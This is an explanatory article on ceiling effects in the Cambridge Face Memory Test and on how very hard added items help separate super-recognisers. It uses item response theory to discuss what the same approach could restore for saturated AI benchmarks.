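# Ceiling effects in the Cambridge Face Memory Test and in AI benchmarks: what adding very hard items can restore

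## The Cambridge Face Memory Test and the question it raises for AI benchmarks

The Cambridge Face Memory Test (CFMT) is a computer-based test of how well people learn and then recognise new faces. Psychologists Brad Duchaine and Ken Nakayama published it in 2006, and researchers first used it to distinguish people with prosopagnosia from people with ordinary face recognition. Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, is a severe difficulty in recognising faces, including those of family members in extreme cases.

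When the researchers publicised their work on face blindness, a few people contacted them claiming to be the opposite, very good with faces (Harvard Magazine, *Scrutinizing facial-recognition ability*, 2009). One of them took the test and scored at the ceiling, the highest score it allows, which was enough to show that the test was too easy for them (Noyes and O'Toole, *Face Recognition Assessments Used in the Study of Super-Recognisers*, 2017). Richard Russell, a colleague of Nakayama's at Harvard, then added 30 very hard items (an item is one scored question or trial). Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama used the longer test to confirm exceptional ability in four people (*Super-recognizers*, 2009).

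AI benchmarks have a similar problem. The best models now score so close together at the top of many standard tests that their scores no longer distinguish them. The obvious remedy is to do what Russell did and add items so hard that even the best test-takers get some wrong. Whether this would work for AI benchmarks depends on how the face test works and what its makers could assume.

### The original form

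The Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying the Super-Recognizers* says the test was originally developed to diagnose prosopagnosia. Duchaine and Nakayama's aim in *The Cambridge Face Memory Test* (2006) was somewhat broader. They wanted a standard test that laboratories could share, so that their results would be comparable, and that would help neurologists and neuropsychologists classify people with impaired face recognition.

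Two tests already served that purpose, but people could do well on both without recognising faces. In the Benton Facial Recognition Test, the target face stays in view beside six others, and the test-taker picks the three that match it. Comparing single features is often enough to do this. In an earlier experiment, a substantial proportion of ordinary participants scored in the normal range when they could see only the eyebrows and hairline. In Warrington's Recognition Memory Test for Faces, the test-taker studies 50 photographs and then picks the familiar one from each of 50 pairs. The photographs also show hair, clothing and posture, and many people still scored in the normal range when experimenters covered the faces.

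Duchaine and Nakayama designed the original 72-item form in 2006 to close both loopholes. Test-takers have to hold several faces in memory, so they can't compare pictures side by side, and the pictures show only the face. They learn the faces of six men in their twenties and early thirties, all with neutral expressions, with the hair cropped out and blemishes removed. Duchaine and Nakayama chose men because earlier studies had found that men and women do equally well with men's faces, while women do better than men with women's faces. They thought six was a challenging but manageable number to learn from brief views.

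The test-taker first learns the procedure in a short practice round that uses the cartoon character Bart Simpson. Every item after that shows three numbered faces together, and the test-taker presses the key for the one that belongs to one of the six men. The other two are distractors, photographed in the same pose and lighting. Nobody tells the test-taker whether an answer was right.

In the first section, the test-taker sees one man turned partly to the left, from the front, and turned partly to the right, for three seconds per view. Three items follow immediately, each containing one of the pictures just studied. The test repeats this for the other five men, making 18 items in total. These items are easy because the test-taker knows which man to look for and can even succeed by remembering the picture rather than the face.

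The second section begins with a 20-second review of all six men from the front. Its 30 items use new pictures, five of each man, in which the pose, the lighting or both have changed. *Individual Differences in the Ability to Recognise Facial Identity* gives two examples, a front view lit from below and a profile turned two-thirds to the left. Any of the six men may now be the right answer. Familiarity alone is a poor guide because many distractors reappear, with only 46 men filling the 144 distractor places in the whole test. Wilson, Freeman and colleagues (2010) explain in *Facial Identity Recognition in the Broader Autism Phenotype* that, because of this repetition, people have to recognise the particular faces they learned.

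The third section follows another 20-second review and has 24 items, four for each man. The pictures are again new, and the makers overlaid them with visual noise, a random graininess that obscures detail. They added the noise "to keep performance away from ceiling", since test-takers have already seen each of the six faces 13 times by this point, and because earlier work indicated that noise makes people rely more on the mental processes specific to faces. So the makers were already trying to avoid a ceiling in 2006, but they had set the difficulty with ordinary participants in mind.

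| Section | Pictures in the items | Items | Correct answers expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same pictures that the test-taker studied | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | New pictures of the same men | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | New pictures with visual noise | 24 | 8 |
| Whole test | | 72 | 24 |

Duchaine and Nakayama also checked that the items depended on face recognition rather than a general skill with pictures. They gave a second group the test with every face upside down, because inversion impairs recognition of faces far more than of most other objects. The second group's average score was 22 percentage points lower.

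### Scores, averages and guessing

A score is the number of items a test-taker gets right, or that number as a percentage of all the items. For example, 54 correct answers on the 72-item original form is a score of 54, or 75%. The standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

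Duchaine and Nakayama tested 50 college-age people, who averaged 57.9 out of 72, with a standard deviation of 7.9. Neuropsychologists often classify a score as impaired when it is two standard deviations below the average, which is about 42 here. A matching convention defines a super-recogniser as someone who scores about two standard deviations above the average, which would be 73.7 here and is higher than the maximum score.

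The figures vary between groups, but the same problem remains. *Individual differences in face identity processing* (McCaffery, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that students at the University of Aberdeen averaged 74% on the same test, with a standard deviation of 14%. Two standard deviations above that average is 102%, which is above the maximum possible score. The test has plenty of room for a cutoff two standard deviations below the average, and its makers cared most about low scores.

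The guessing rate is the share of items that a test-taker would get right by picking answers at random. With three faces to choose from, it is one in three, so a person who recognised nobody would average 24 correct answers out of 72. The standard deviation of a purely random score is 4, which puts most guessers between 16 and 32. Scores in that range therefore give little information about ability, and the test's useful range runs from somewhere above it up to 72.

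### Benchmarks and frontier models

An AI benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and researchers run AI models on it, and each model usually gets a single score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists the common uses: comparing models, measuring performance, tracking progress and finding weaknesses. Once set up, the test runs without direct human intervention, so a developer can easily repeat it many times while a model is still in training.

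The terms used for the face test apply to AI benchmarks with little change. The model is the test-taker, and each question or task is an item. The guessing rate is one in four when each question has four answer options, and close to zero when the model must write a working program or give an exact number. The answer key is the set of answers counted as correct, or the automatic checks used to score responses.

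A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when enough stronger models appear. Frontier models are roughly comparable to the super-recognisers who took the original form, in that the test items may be too easy for them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a benchmark's value depends on how well it distinguishes between models. They found that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, meaning that the top models score near the ceiling and the differences between their scores are too small to be statistically reliable.

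### Five conditions for the analogy

An easy test could not measure the best face recognisers, but very hard items distinguished them from everyone else. Frontier models now bunch at the top of their benchmarks in much the same way. By analogy, very hard items should separate them too, but this follows only if five conditions hold for AI models as well as for people.

1. The best test-takers differ although their scores do not. Equal scores at the ceiling can hide unequal abilities, but they can also come from abilities that really are equal, and then there is nothing for harder items to find. With faces there was outside evidence of a difference before anyone built a harder test. The people who contacted the researchers told of recognising others after they had aged, shaved off a beard or changed their hair. For AI models the corresponding evidence would have to come from other tests or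 from practical work. Akhtar and colleagues note a further possibility: if a benchmark was a valid test of some task, its saturation can mean that models have solved the task.

2. Items can be made on which the best test-takers differ. Difficulty by itself is not enough. An item that every frontier model fails separates them no better than an item that every one of them passes. The useful items lie in between, where some of the best succeed and others fail, and the people who write the items have to be able to find that region. In the face test they could change the pictures, with a new angle, worse light or more noise, and see how people fared. A benchmark author may have to think of new problems that are difficult for the strongest models in existence.

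3. The new items measure the same ability as the old ones. An item can be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with the purpose of the test. A face under heavy noise might reward patience or sharp eyesight, and a long, oddly worded question might reward a model's tolerance for long, odd questions. Duchaine and Nakayama had some reassurance on this point within the original form, where scores on the noisy third section had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on the second (a correlation of 1 would mean that either score predicts the other perfectly). Each further step up in difficulty needs evidence of its own.

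4. The answer keys are right. In the face test the key is a matter of record, since the makers know which photograph shows which man. A benchmark question at the edge of expert knowledge has no such record behind it. Someone must work out the answer, and few people may be competent to check it. Mistakes also weigh more near the ceiling than elsewhere. Where the leading models are only an item or two apart, as *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out, one or two poor items can decide their ranking.

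5. The new headroom lasts, and scores stay comparable. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score that the test allows. The makers of the face test could reasonably assume that people in general would not become much better at recognising faces within a few years, so that items which were hard when they made them would stay hard. AI developers are trying to make each model better than the last, and they can run a benchmark as often as they like along the way. Comparability is a separate matter. Russell put the 30 new items after the 72 old ones, so a score on the first 72 can still be set beside scores from 2006. The same layout survives in a later version with women's faces, whose users, according to the test makers' web page *Tests of Unfamiliar Facial Identity Memory*, can drop the last 30 items if they prefer a test of 72. A benchmark whose authors replace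 the old questions with harder ones offers no such common part, and its new scores need some other link to the old.

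## What a ceiling effect hides, and why harder items reveal it

A ceiling effect occurs when people differ in the ability a test measures but score near the maximum because the items are too easy for them. The effect therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on the items.

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. The items are too hard for some test-takers, so their scores bunch near the lowest possible score or the guessing rate.

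If high scores bunch because test-takers really are equally able, harder items will only lower all scores by the same amount, apart from chance. Harder items also can't help when test-takers have mastered a task that has no higher levels, such as naming the 26 letters of the alphabet.

### The item response curve

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place people's ability and items' difficulty on one scale. Many large-scale testing programmes use it to build and score their tests, according to Livingston, in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*. The models describe each item by a curve, which gives the probability that a person of a certain ability will answer the item correctly. A common version, the three-parameter logistic model, has this formula:

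P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability of a correct answer.
- θ (the Greek letter theta) is the person's ability. The scale has no natural zero, so testers often set the average of some reference group at 0, and most people then fall between −3 and +3.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination. The larger it is, the more steeply the curve rises around b.
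- c is the probability that a person of extremely low ability answers correctly, mainly by guessing.
- exp means the exponential function: exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and P is halfway between c and 1, which is 50% if guessing never works and 67% if it works one time in three. In practice, c is often lower than one divided by the number of options. *The Three-Parameter Model* (de Ayala, 2022) explains that this happens because people who don't know the answer find some wrong options more attractive than others, so they don't choose at random.

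The expected test score for a person of a given ability is the sum of the probabilities for all the items. Suppose a test has 72 identical items, each with a = 1 and three options, so c = 1/3.

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Chance of a correct answer | Expected score out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 35% | 24.9 |
| −2 | 41% | 29.7 |
| 0 | 67% | 48.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 66.3 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 71.1 |
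| 6 | 99.8% | 71.9 |

Ability rises by two units with each row. Going from 0 to 2 raises the expected score by 18 points, but going from 4 to 6 raises it by less than one. That flat stretch is the ceiling, and the one at the top of the table is the floor. Where the curve is flat, the expected score "is not very sensitive to differences in ..." (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*).

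### Why an item works best when it matches the person

Item response theory also has a measure of how much one answer reveals about a person's ability, which it calls information. If guessing never works (c = 0), an item's information is

a²P(1 − P)

Information is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single answer scored 0 or 1. The slope, aP(1 − P), is how fast the chance of success changes as ability changes. The variance, P(1 − P), measures how much luck there is in the answer. The result is a²P(1 − P).

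P(1 − P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², so it is largest when P is one half. With c = 0, that happens exactly where ability equals difficulty. An item that someone is almost certain to get right is less informative because a correct answer barely changes the estimate of their ability, and a wrong answer, which would change it more, is rare.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information (a = 1, c = 0) | Items needed to match one item at 50% |
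|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 13 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 50 |

An item's difficulty doesn't have to match a person's ability exactly. An item that a person gets right 80% of the time is still nearly two-thirds as informative as a perfectly matched one. Information drops steeply above 90%, where people at a ceiling score.

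The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is one divided by the square root of the total. Partchev uses a five-item test with difficulties of −2.2, −1.5, 0, 1 and 2. With a = 1 and c = 0, the standard error is about 1.1 for a person of ability 0 and 2.4 for a person of ability 4. Adding an item with a difficulty of 4 would more than double the information about the stronger person and reduce their standard error to 1.5, but it would hardly change the error for the average person. Harder items therefore improve measurement at the top without making other people's estimates worse, although they do take up those people's time.

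Guessing makes items less informative and, as de Ayala shows, moves the peak of an item's information slightly above its difficulty. With three options and a guessing rate (c) of one in three, the peak is only about half as high as without guessing, and it lies where people get 73% right. At a success rate of 98%, guessing removes almost no information, because a person who knows nearly all the answers rarely guesses. Guessing therefore mostly reduces the information from hard items, which are the ones a tester would add to raise a ceiling. A sensible response is to write these items so that the best test-takers get somewhat more than half right.

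Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. An item with half the slope carries a quarter of the information, even if its difficulty fits well. Encouragingly, de Ayala found that in tests from a large 1988 survey of American pupils, harder items tended to have steeper slopes, with a correlation of 0.25 in reading and 0.59 in mathematics. Those items were hard for schoolchildren, though, and the theory doesn't guarantee that items at the limit of anyone's ability will behave the same way. An item that is hard because its wording is unclear may have almost no slope.

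Testers can use these curves to fit a test to a particular group. Jeckeln and colleagues took this approach with the Triad Identity Matching test, a face identification test they developed with professional forensic examiners in mind. Once testers know how difficult each item is, they can drop the ones that are too easy or too hard for the group.

### Why a perfect score has no upper bound

A standard way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which finds the value of θ that makes a person's actual answers most probable. When someone gets some items right and others wrong, there is usually a best value, because higher ability would make the wrong answers too improbable and lower ability would make the right ones too improbable.

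A perfect score includes no wrong answers to pull the ability estimate down. The probability of a perfect score is the product of the probabilities of getting each item right. Each of these rises with ability, so the product keeps rising towards 1 and never peaks. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates this with an imaginary test-taker, Wonder Woman, who gets both items right on a two-item test. She has no maximum-likelihood estimate or, as Partchev puts it, her estimate is plus infinity.

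A perfect score sets a rough lower bound on ability. Someone who gets 96% of such items right would score 72 out of 72 only about one time in twenty, so a perfect scorer's true success rate is probably above 96%. But it could be 98%, 99.5% or 99.99%. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* describes the ability behind a perfect score as "extreme, but indefinitely located".

Testing programmes still have to report a number for someone who answers every item correctly. The usual remedy is to add an assumption that doesn't come from the answers. The argument is that the tester must have thought the test suitable, so the person's ability is probably only a little beyond its range. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) compares several remedies of this general kind, using simulated data and results from a working school test. These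 remedies are reasonable for reporting scores, but they can't rank two people who both answered every item on the same test correctly, because both get the same number.

### Two people near the ceiling

A ceiling can hide a large difference between two people. If Anna answers 98% of easy items correctly and Ben answers 99.5%, their scores differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but Anna makes four times as many mistakes.

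On 72 easy items Anna can expect 70.6 correct answers and Ben 71.6, a difference of about 1.1 points. To judge whether that is much, compare it with the standard error of the difference, which is how far the gap between two scores typically strays from its expected value by chance. The variance of a score on n equally difficult items is nP(1 − P), provided that the answers are independent. For the difference between two people the variances add up:

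√(72 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 72 × 0.995 × 0.005) ≈ 1.33

The expected difference is therefore about 0.8 standard errors, but researchers commonly want about two before calling a difference reliable. Anna has a 23% chance of a perfect score (0.98 to the power of 72), and Ben has a 70% chance. In a single sitting, they tie about 26% of the time, and Anna scores higher about 9% of the time.

If they now take 30 hard items, of which Anna gets 60% right and Ben 80%, their expected scores are 18 and 24. The standard error of the difference has grown to 3.5 because each answer is less predictable, but the gap between their expected scores has grown proportionally more. The six-point gap is 1.7 standard errors, and Ben scores higher about 94% of the time.

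| | 72 easy items | 30 hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's expected score | 70.6 | 18 |
| Ben's expected score | 71.6 | 24 |
| Expected difference | 1.1 | 6 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Difference in standard errors | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The item response curve predicts the bigger gap on the hard items, so the example doesn't have to assume it. With three options, a guessing rate of one in three and a = 1, success rates of 98% and 99.5% put Ben about 1.4 units of ability above Anna. If Anna then gets 60% of some harder items right, the same 1.4 units imply that Ben gets 82%, very close to the figure in the example. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 1.5 percentage points on the easy items and 22 points on the harder ones.

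Even with the hard items included, the difference across all 102 items is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### When extra items help little or not at all

More easy items would also separate Anna and Ben eventually, but slowly. The expected difference between their scores grows in proportion to the number of items, while its standard error grows with the square root of that number, so a tester needs four times as many items to double the difference relative to its standard error. Matching the 30 hard items would take about 328 easy ones.

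Even with well-chosen items, a test can measure ability only so precisely. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, assumes that all items have the same slope and that guessing never works. As *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) shows in its introduction to a software package for analysing tests, the standard error of an ability estimate under this model cannot fall below 2/√k, where k is the number of items. The minimum is 0.24 for 72 items and 0.20 for 102, and it applies only to someone whose ability exactly matches the difficulty of every item. With 72 easy items, the error under the same model would be about 0.8 for Anna and 1.7 for Ben, which is larger than the gap between them.

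Items that are too hard for everyone are worse than easy ones if guessing is possible. Suppose the 30 new items have three options each, and Anna and Ben can only guess at random. Each can expect to get 10 right, so the expected difference in their total scores stays at 1.1 points. But guessing adds variance, which raises the standard error of the difference from 1.3 to 3.9 points. The expected difference therefore falls from 0.8 standard errors to 0.3, and the longer test ranks them less reliably than the shorter one.

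If guessing never works, impossible items leave the differences between scores unchanged, because everyone scores zero on them. A benchmark made up entirely of such items would have a floor effect instead of a ceiling effect, though some of the items might become useful when stronger models arrive. Until then, nobody can estimate how hard they are. An item that everyone fails has no finite difficulty estimate, for the same reason that a perfect score has no finite ability estimate.

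All these calculations assume that, among people of equal ability, getting one item right does not make a person more likely to get another right. Several questions about the same passage or diagram may break this assumption, because someone who misreads the passage can get them all wrong. De Ayala warns that analysts who ignore this overlap overestimate the test's information. Thirty hard questions on variations of one problem may provide much less information than thirty separate ones.

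### Item response analyses of the original form

Items in the face test could overlap, because each of the six men is the right answer to 12 of the 72 items. Someone who remembers one man well could do better on all 12. Cho, Wilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Item Response Theory Analyses of the Cambridge Face Memory Test (CFMT)*, checked for this with a factor analysis, which identifies items that people tend to get right or wrong together. They found one general factor across the whole test and three smaller ones that grouped items by the man to recognise. The smaller factors were minor enough to ignore, so they fitted a model with a single ability.

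They also looked for items that were harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability. They found little evidence of such items when comparing men with women or younger with older participants, so the test can fairly compare these groups. Women had slightly higher face recognition ability on average, by 0.184 on the model's scale.

In an earlier analysis, *Capturing Specific Abilities as a Window into Human Individuality*, Wilmer, Germine and colleagues (2012) used item-by-item results from 1,471 people who took the test online. They analysed memory tests for abstract art and word pairs in a similar way, and found that face recognition was clearly separate from more general visual and verbal recognition. Their sample was large enough for this kind of work. De Ayala concludes from simulation studies that about 1,000 people may be enough to estimate the three-parameter model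 reasonably well under favourable conditions, but recommends more. That number is hard to reach for an AI benchmark, because there are always far fewer than a thousand frontier models.

Cho and colleagues found that the items covered a wide range of ability and that the test was precise over much of it. That range can still end below super-recognisers, who hit the test's ceiling. If ability follows a bell curve, about 2% of people are at least two standard deviations above the average, which would be about 33 people in a sample of 1,471. Duchaine and Nakayama's participants averaged 80% correct, while a three-option item is most informative for people who have about a 73% chance of answering it correctly. If all 72 items were equally difficult, the original form would therefore be most precise for people slightly below average, and its precision would fall steadily from there to the top.

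## The fourth section of the face test and how well it separates people

A score of 42 or less out of 72 on the original form counts towards a diagnosis of prosopagnosia, as Bobak, Pampoulov and Bate (2016) explain in *Detecting Superior Face Recognition Skills in a Large Sample*. No score can mark out a super-recogniser in the same way, because the conventional cut-off is above the maximum. By Duchaine and Nakayama's norms (an average of 57.9, with a standard deviation of 7.9), the distance from the average to a perfect score is only

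(72 − 57.9)/7.9 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

If scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 27 would score 72 or higher, but the maximum score on the original form is 72.

Duchaine and Nakayama did not regard this as a fault. They wrote that the scores "do not suffer from ceiling or floor effects", which was fair for the people they tested. Their paper gives the range of scores as 43 to 72 in one place and 43 to 71 in another, so the best of the 50 participants missed at most one item. But participants were closer to the ceiling than the total suggests, because they made few mistakes on the 18 items of the first section, and one of the other 54 items did not separate them.

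According to Noyes and O'Toole, one super-recogniser's score alerted Russell to the problem. That score would be weak evidence on its own, since an ordinary participant had already come within one item of the maximum. It mattered because the test had no higher score to distinguish the super-recogniser from that participant.

The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning reports in a teaching blog that three of the four people in the 2009 study had perfect scores and the fourth missed one item. The blog doesn't specify which form of the test they took, but these scores fit the original form. Super-recognisers who took the extended form in a later study averaged 95 out of 102, so three perfect scores out of four on it would be surprising.

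### The 30 added items

Russell's new items use the same six men, so test-takers have no new faces to learn, and they still choose among three faces. The items are harder because the pictures differ much more from the ones people studied. Bobak and colleagues list changes in pose, facial expression and how much of the head is visible, with heavy visual noise over every picture.

In the fourth section, test-takers have to work out how a man they studied with a neutral expression would look in profile or with a different expression. Heavier noise also hides more of each face than in the third section, where the noise blurs the faces but leaves most of their detail and layout visible.

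Accounts of the cropping differ slightly. Noyes and O'Toole write that the new pictures were either uncropped or in profile, with extra noise in both cases. Bobak and colleagues write that some pictures show only the face, while others include the hairstyle and neck. The two descriptions agree if the closely cropped pictures are profiles. Test-takers have not seen these men's hair before this section, so seeing it doesn't help them recognize the men, and it changes the look of heads they know only as cropped faces.

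Russell also made the wrong answers, or distractors, recur more often in the fourth section. In the original form, each distractor appears about three times on average, while test-takers see each of the six target faces 17 times. By the end of the third section, the right answer therefore tends to look more familiar than the two faces beside it, even to someone who couldn't say which of the six men it is. Repeating the distractors more often narrows this gap, so people who simply pick the most familiar face are more likely to go wrong.

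The items are hard in several ways at once, so a wrong answer can't be traced to a particular difficulty. With this much noise, it is also less certain that the items still measure memory for faces. The longer test has 102 items, and someone guessing would get 34 right on average.

### Four super-recognisers and 25 controls

Russell and colleagues compared the four people who claimed exceptional ability with 25 controls, people who had made no such claim.

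Everyone also took the Before They Were Famous test, which uses photographs of celebrities from before they became well known, mostly from childhood. Noyes and O'Toole describe a version with 56 pictures. Test-takers score by naming the person or giving a fact that fits nobody else. The test was a valuable check because it has so little in common with the Cambridge Face Memory Test. People learned these faces in ordinary life, and the celebrities are hard to recognize because of their age in the photographs rather than noise or lighting.

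A third test, the Cambridge Face Perception Test, requires no memory for faces. Test-takers have one minute to arrange six faces by their likeness to a target face. The six are morphs, computer blends that contain between 28% and 88% of the target. Each face adds one error for every place it is away from its correct position. The test has eight rounds with upright faces and eight with inverted ones. Random ordering would produce about 93 errors on the upright rounds.

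Each of the four super-recognizers scored higher than every control on both recognition tests, and they were significantly better than average on the perception test. When the faces were upside down, their accuracy fell more than the controls' did, while the accuracy of people with lifelong prosopagnosia fell less than the controls'.

Outscoring all 25 controls is only modest evidence about any one person, because someone no better than the controls would come top among 26 people about 4% of the time. The evidence about the four as a group is much stronger. If all four had ordinary ability, they would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of filling the top four places among 29 people, and they did so on two very different tests.

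Bobak and colleagues nevertheless criticise Russell and colleagues for comparing the four with the controls as a group, whereas neuropsychologists usually check each person against a cut-off. They also object that the published study includes no average for the controls, so nobody can repeat the comparison or work out how many standard deviations above average each of the four was. From the published scatterplot, they judge that at least one control, and possibly three, scored low enough to suggest prosopagnosia. At a prevalence of 3%, a group of 25 would on average contain fewer than one such person.

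The possible cases of prosopagnosia among the controls matter less than the small size of the group. Very weak controls lower a group's average and widen its spread, but they don't change its highest score, which each of the four beat. With only 25 controls, however, that score is a poor estimate of where the top 2% of the population begins.

The correlations between the two recognition tests probably also overstate how well either test predicts the other in the general population. Russell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the celebrity test and the original form, and of 0.71 with the extended form. But four of the 29 people they tested (14%) were super-recognisers, compared with at most about 2.5% of the population. Four people who score very high on both tests raise the correlation however the other 25 score.

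Russell and colleagues concluded that super-recognisers are "about as good" with faces as people with lifelong prosopagnosia are bad. According to The Psychologist, they based the comparison on the number of standard deviations from the population average on the Cambridge test. By the 2006 norms, nobody can score more than 1.8 standard deviations above average on the original form, whereas Duchaine and Nakayama's eight participants with prosopagnosia averaged 37, which is 2.6 below. The abilities may well be symmetrical, but only a test with a higher ceiling could show it.

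### The 2012 follow-up

Three years later, *Developmental Prosopagnosia and Super-Recognition*, by Russell, Chatterjee and Nakayama, tested whether people differ in face recognition because some are better at perceiving surface reflectance (how the skin reflects light), and found evidence against this. Participants also took the extended form, and this time the researchers published averages. The 26 controls averaged 75.2 out of 102, with a standard deviation of 11.6. The super-recognisers averaged 95.0, with a standard deviation of only 1.9.

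The gap of almost 20 points amounts to only 1.7 standard deviations because the controls' scores varied widely. The conventional threshold for a super-recogniser is two standard deviations above the control average, which here would be 98.4. The average super-recogniser in this study scored more than three points below that.

Bobak and colleagues mention a more cautious method for small control groups, a modified t-test that compares one person with the group. It widens the standard deviation slightly, because the average of a few people is itself uncertain. With n controls, the formula is

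t = (score − control average)/(standard deviation × √((n + 1)/n))

For a score of 95, t is 19.8/(11.6 × √(27/26)), or about 1.67. With 26 controls, t must exceed 1.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if researchers test only for unusually high scores. The lowest score that reaches significance is therefore 96.

The super-recognisers were still clearly a different group. They typically scored around 95, while only about 4% of controls would score that high if control scores follow a bell curve. Bobak and colleagues point out that the study reports no individual scores, although studies of prosopagnosia usually do. It is therefore unclear how many of the super-recognisers would qualify individually.

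### Norms from 254 young adults

Estimating a cut-off in the tail of a distribution requires a large comparison group, because errors in the estimated average and standard deviation both affect it. The standard error of a cut-off two standard deviations above the average is about 4 points with 26 controls and about 1.3 points with 254 people.

Bobak and colleagues tested 254 people in Bournemouth, all white and raised in Britain, aged 18 to 35 with an average age of 21. They recruited students and visitors to the university without regard to their skill with faces. The last column of the table rescales scores so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, to make the four sections easier to compare.

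| Section | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected from guessing | Average on a scale from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.70 out of 18 | 0.79 | 6 | 98% |
| 2 | 23.04 out of 30 | 5.11 | 10 | 65% |
| 3 | 16.39 out of 24 | 4.61 | 8 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.60 out of 30 | 4.21 | 10 | 18% |
| Whole test | 70.72 out of 102 | 12.32 | 34 | 54% |

Total scores closely followed a bell curve and did not bunch near the maximum, so the extended form had no ceiling effect in this group. Two standard deviations above the average was 95.36, and six people scored 96 or higher, four men and two women. Women had the higher average, 72.2 against 68.7, but the men's scores were more spread out, which put more of them at the top.

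The overall average is 4.5 points lower than in 2012. Bobak and colleagues suggest that the faces, mostly photographed around Boston, may suit British test-takers less well. They also note that the 2012 controls were 42 years old on average and that face recognition may keep improving well into adulthood. A poor match with the faces is somewhat less likely because the British group averaged 57.1 on the first 72 items, very close to the 57.9 of Duchaine and Nakayama's participants, who were of similar age. The gap could also be due to chance, because with so few controls in 2012 it is 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance.

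The next table compares the upper limits of the two forms.

| Comparison group | Form | Average | Two standard deviations above average | Distance from average to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 2006 | Original | 57.9 | 73.7 (impossible) | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 26 people, 2012 | Extended | 75.2 | 98.4 | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 254 people, 2016 | Extended | 70.7 | 95.4 | 2.5 standard deviations |

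The extra items brought the conventional cut-off within the test's range. If ability follows a bell curve, a perfect score marks roughly the best person in 27 on the original form and, on the 2016 norms, the best in 180 on the extended form. That is a considerable improvement from 30 items, but the new ceiling is still close. Harvard Magazine reported in 2009 that super-recognisers score more than three standard deviations above the mean. On these norms, that would require about 82 on the original form, where the maximum is 72, or 108 on the extended form, where it is 102, so the figure must come from another test or another comparison group.

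### A floor for most people

The average of 13.6 on the fourth section is 3.6 points better than guessing. Guessers' scores would have a standard deviation of 2.6, and about 98% of guessers would get 15 or fewer right. If the section scores follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of the British participants also got 15 or fewer right. For any one of those people, we can't rule out guessing from the section score. Bobak and colleagues call this an "apparent floor effect" and suggest that the visual noise in the pictures makes it nearly impossible for a typical person to recognize the faces.

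The section was not pure chance even for this group. Its standard deviation, 4.2, is well above the 2.7 or so that luck alone would produce among people who all had the same ability. A standard formula, Kuder–Richardson 21, turns such figures into an estimate of reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. For a section with k items, average M and standard deviation s, it is

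(k/(k − 1)) × (1 − M(k − M)/(ks²))

This gives reliabilities of 0.82 for the second section, 0.79 for the third and 0.60 for the fourth. The formula treats all items in a section as equally hard and tends to underestimate reliability slightly when they aren't. Even so, the fourth section was clearly the least reliable of the three for ordinary people. It makes up 29% of the items but, on these estimates, contributes over 40% of the random error in the total score. A researcher who wants to compare people of average ability would lose little by stopping after 72 items.

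Men's and women's scores show how a ceiling and a floor can hide the same difference. Women scored 2.2 points higher than men on the second section and 1.5 points higher on the third, and both differences were statistically significant. On the first section, where nearly everyone scored close to the maximum of 18, the difference was 0.15 points. On the fourth and hardest section, men were ahead by 0.3 points, which is well within chance. Bobak and colleagues also consider another explanation for the result on the fourth section, that women are better at a way of processing faces that heavy noise makes impossible.

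### Telling super-recognisers from other people

The fourth section is much better suited to the people Russell made it for. The super-recognisers of 2012 averaged 95 out of 102, so even if they got all of the first 72 items right, they must have averaged at least 23 out of 30 (77%) on the fourth section. The British group averaged 45%. The item response curve implies that a three-option item is most informative for people who get it right about 73% of the time, so the new items are close to the ideal difficulty for super-recognisers.

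The extended form can therefore separate very good face recognisers from average ones. The four people in the 2009 study beat all their controls, the group averages in 2012 were almost 20 points apart, and the 2016 cut-off was well below the maximum. It is less clear that a person above the cut-off belongs to a special group.

A cut-off two standard deviations above the average selects about 2.3% of people on any test whose scores follow a bell curve. In a group of 254, that would be about 5.8 people, and Bobak and colleagues found six. They would have found about six whether or not super-recognisers differ in kind from everyone else. They acknowledge this and say it limits the case for calling the six genuine super-recognisers. They consider such cut-offs "rather arbitrary placeholders" until researchers can tie a threshold to what people can do. Their data suggest a continuum from prosopagnosia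 to super-recognition.

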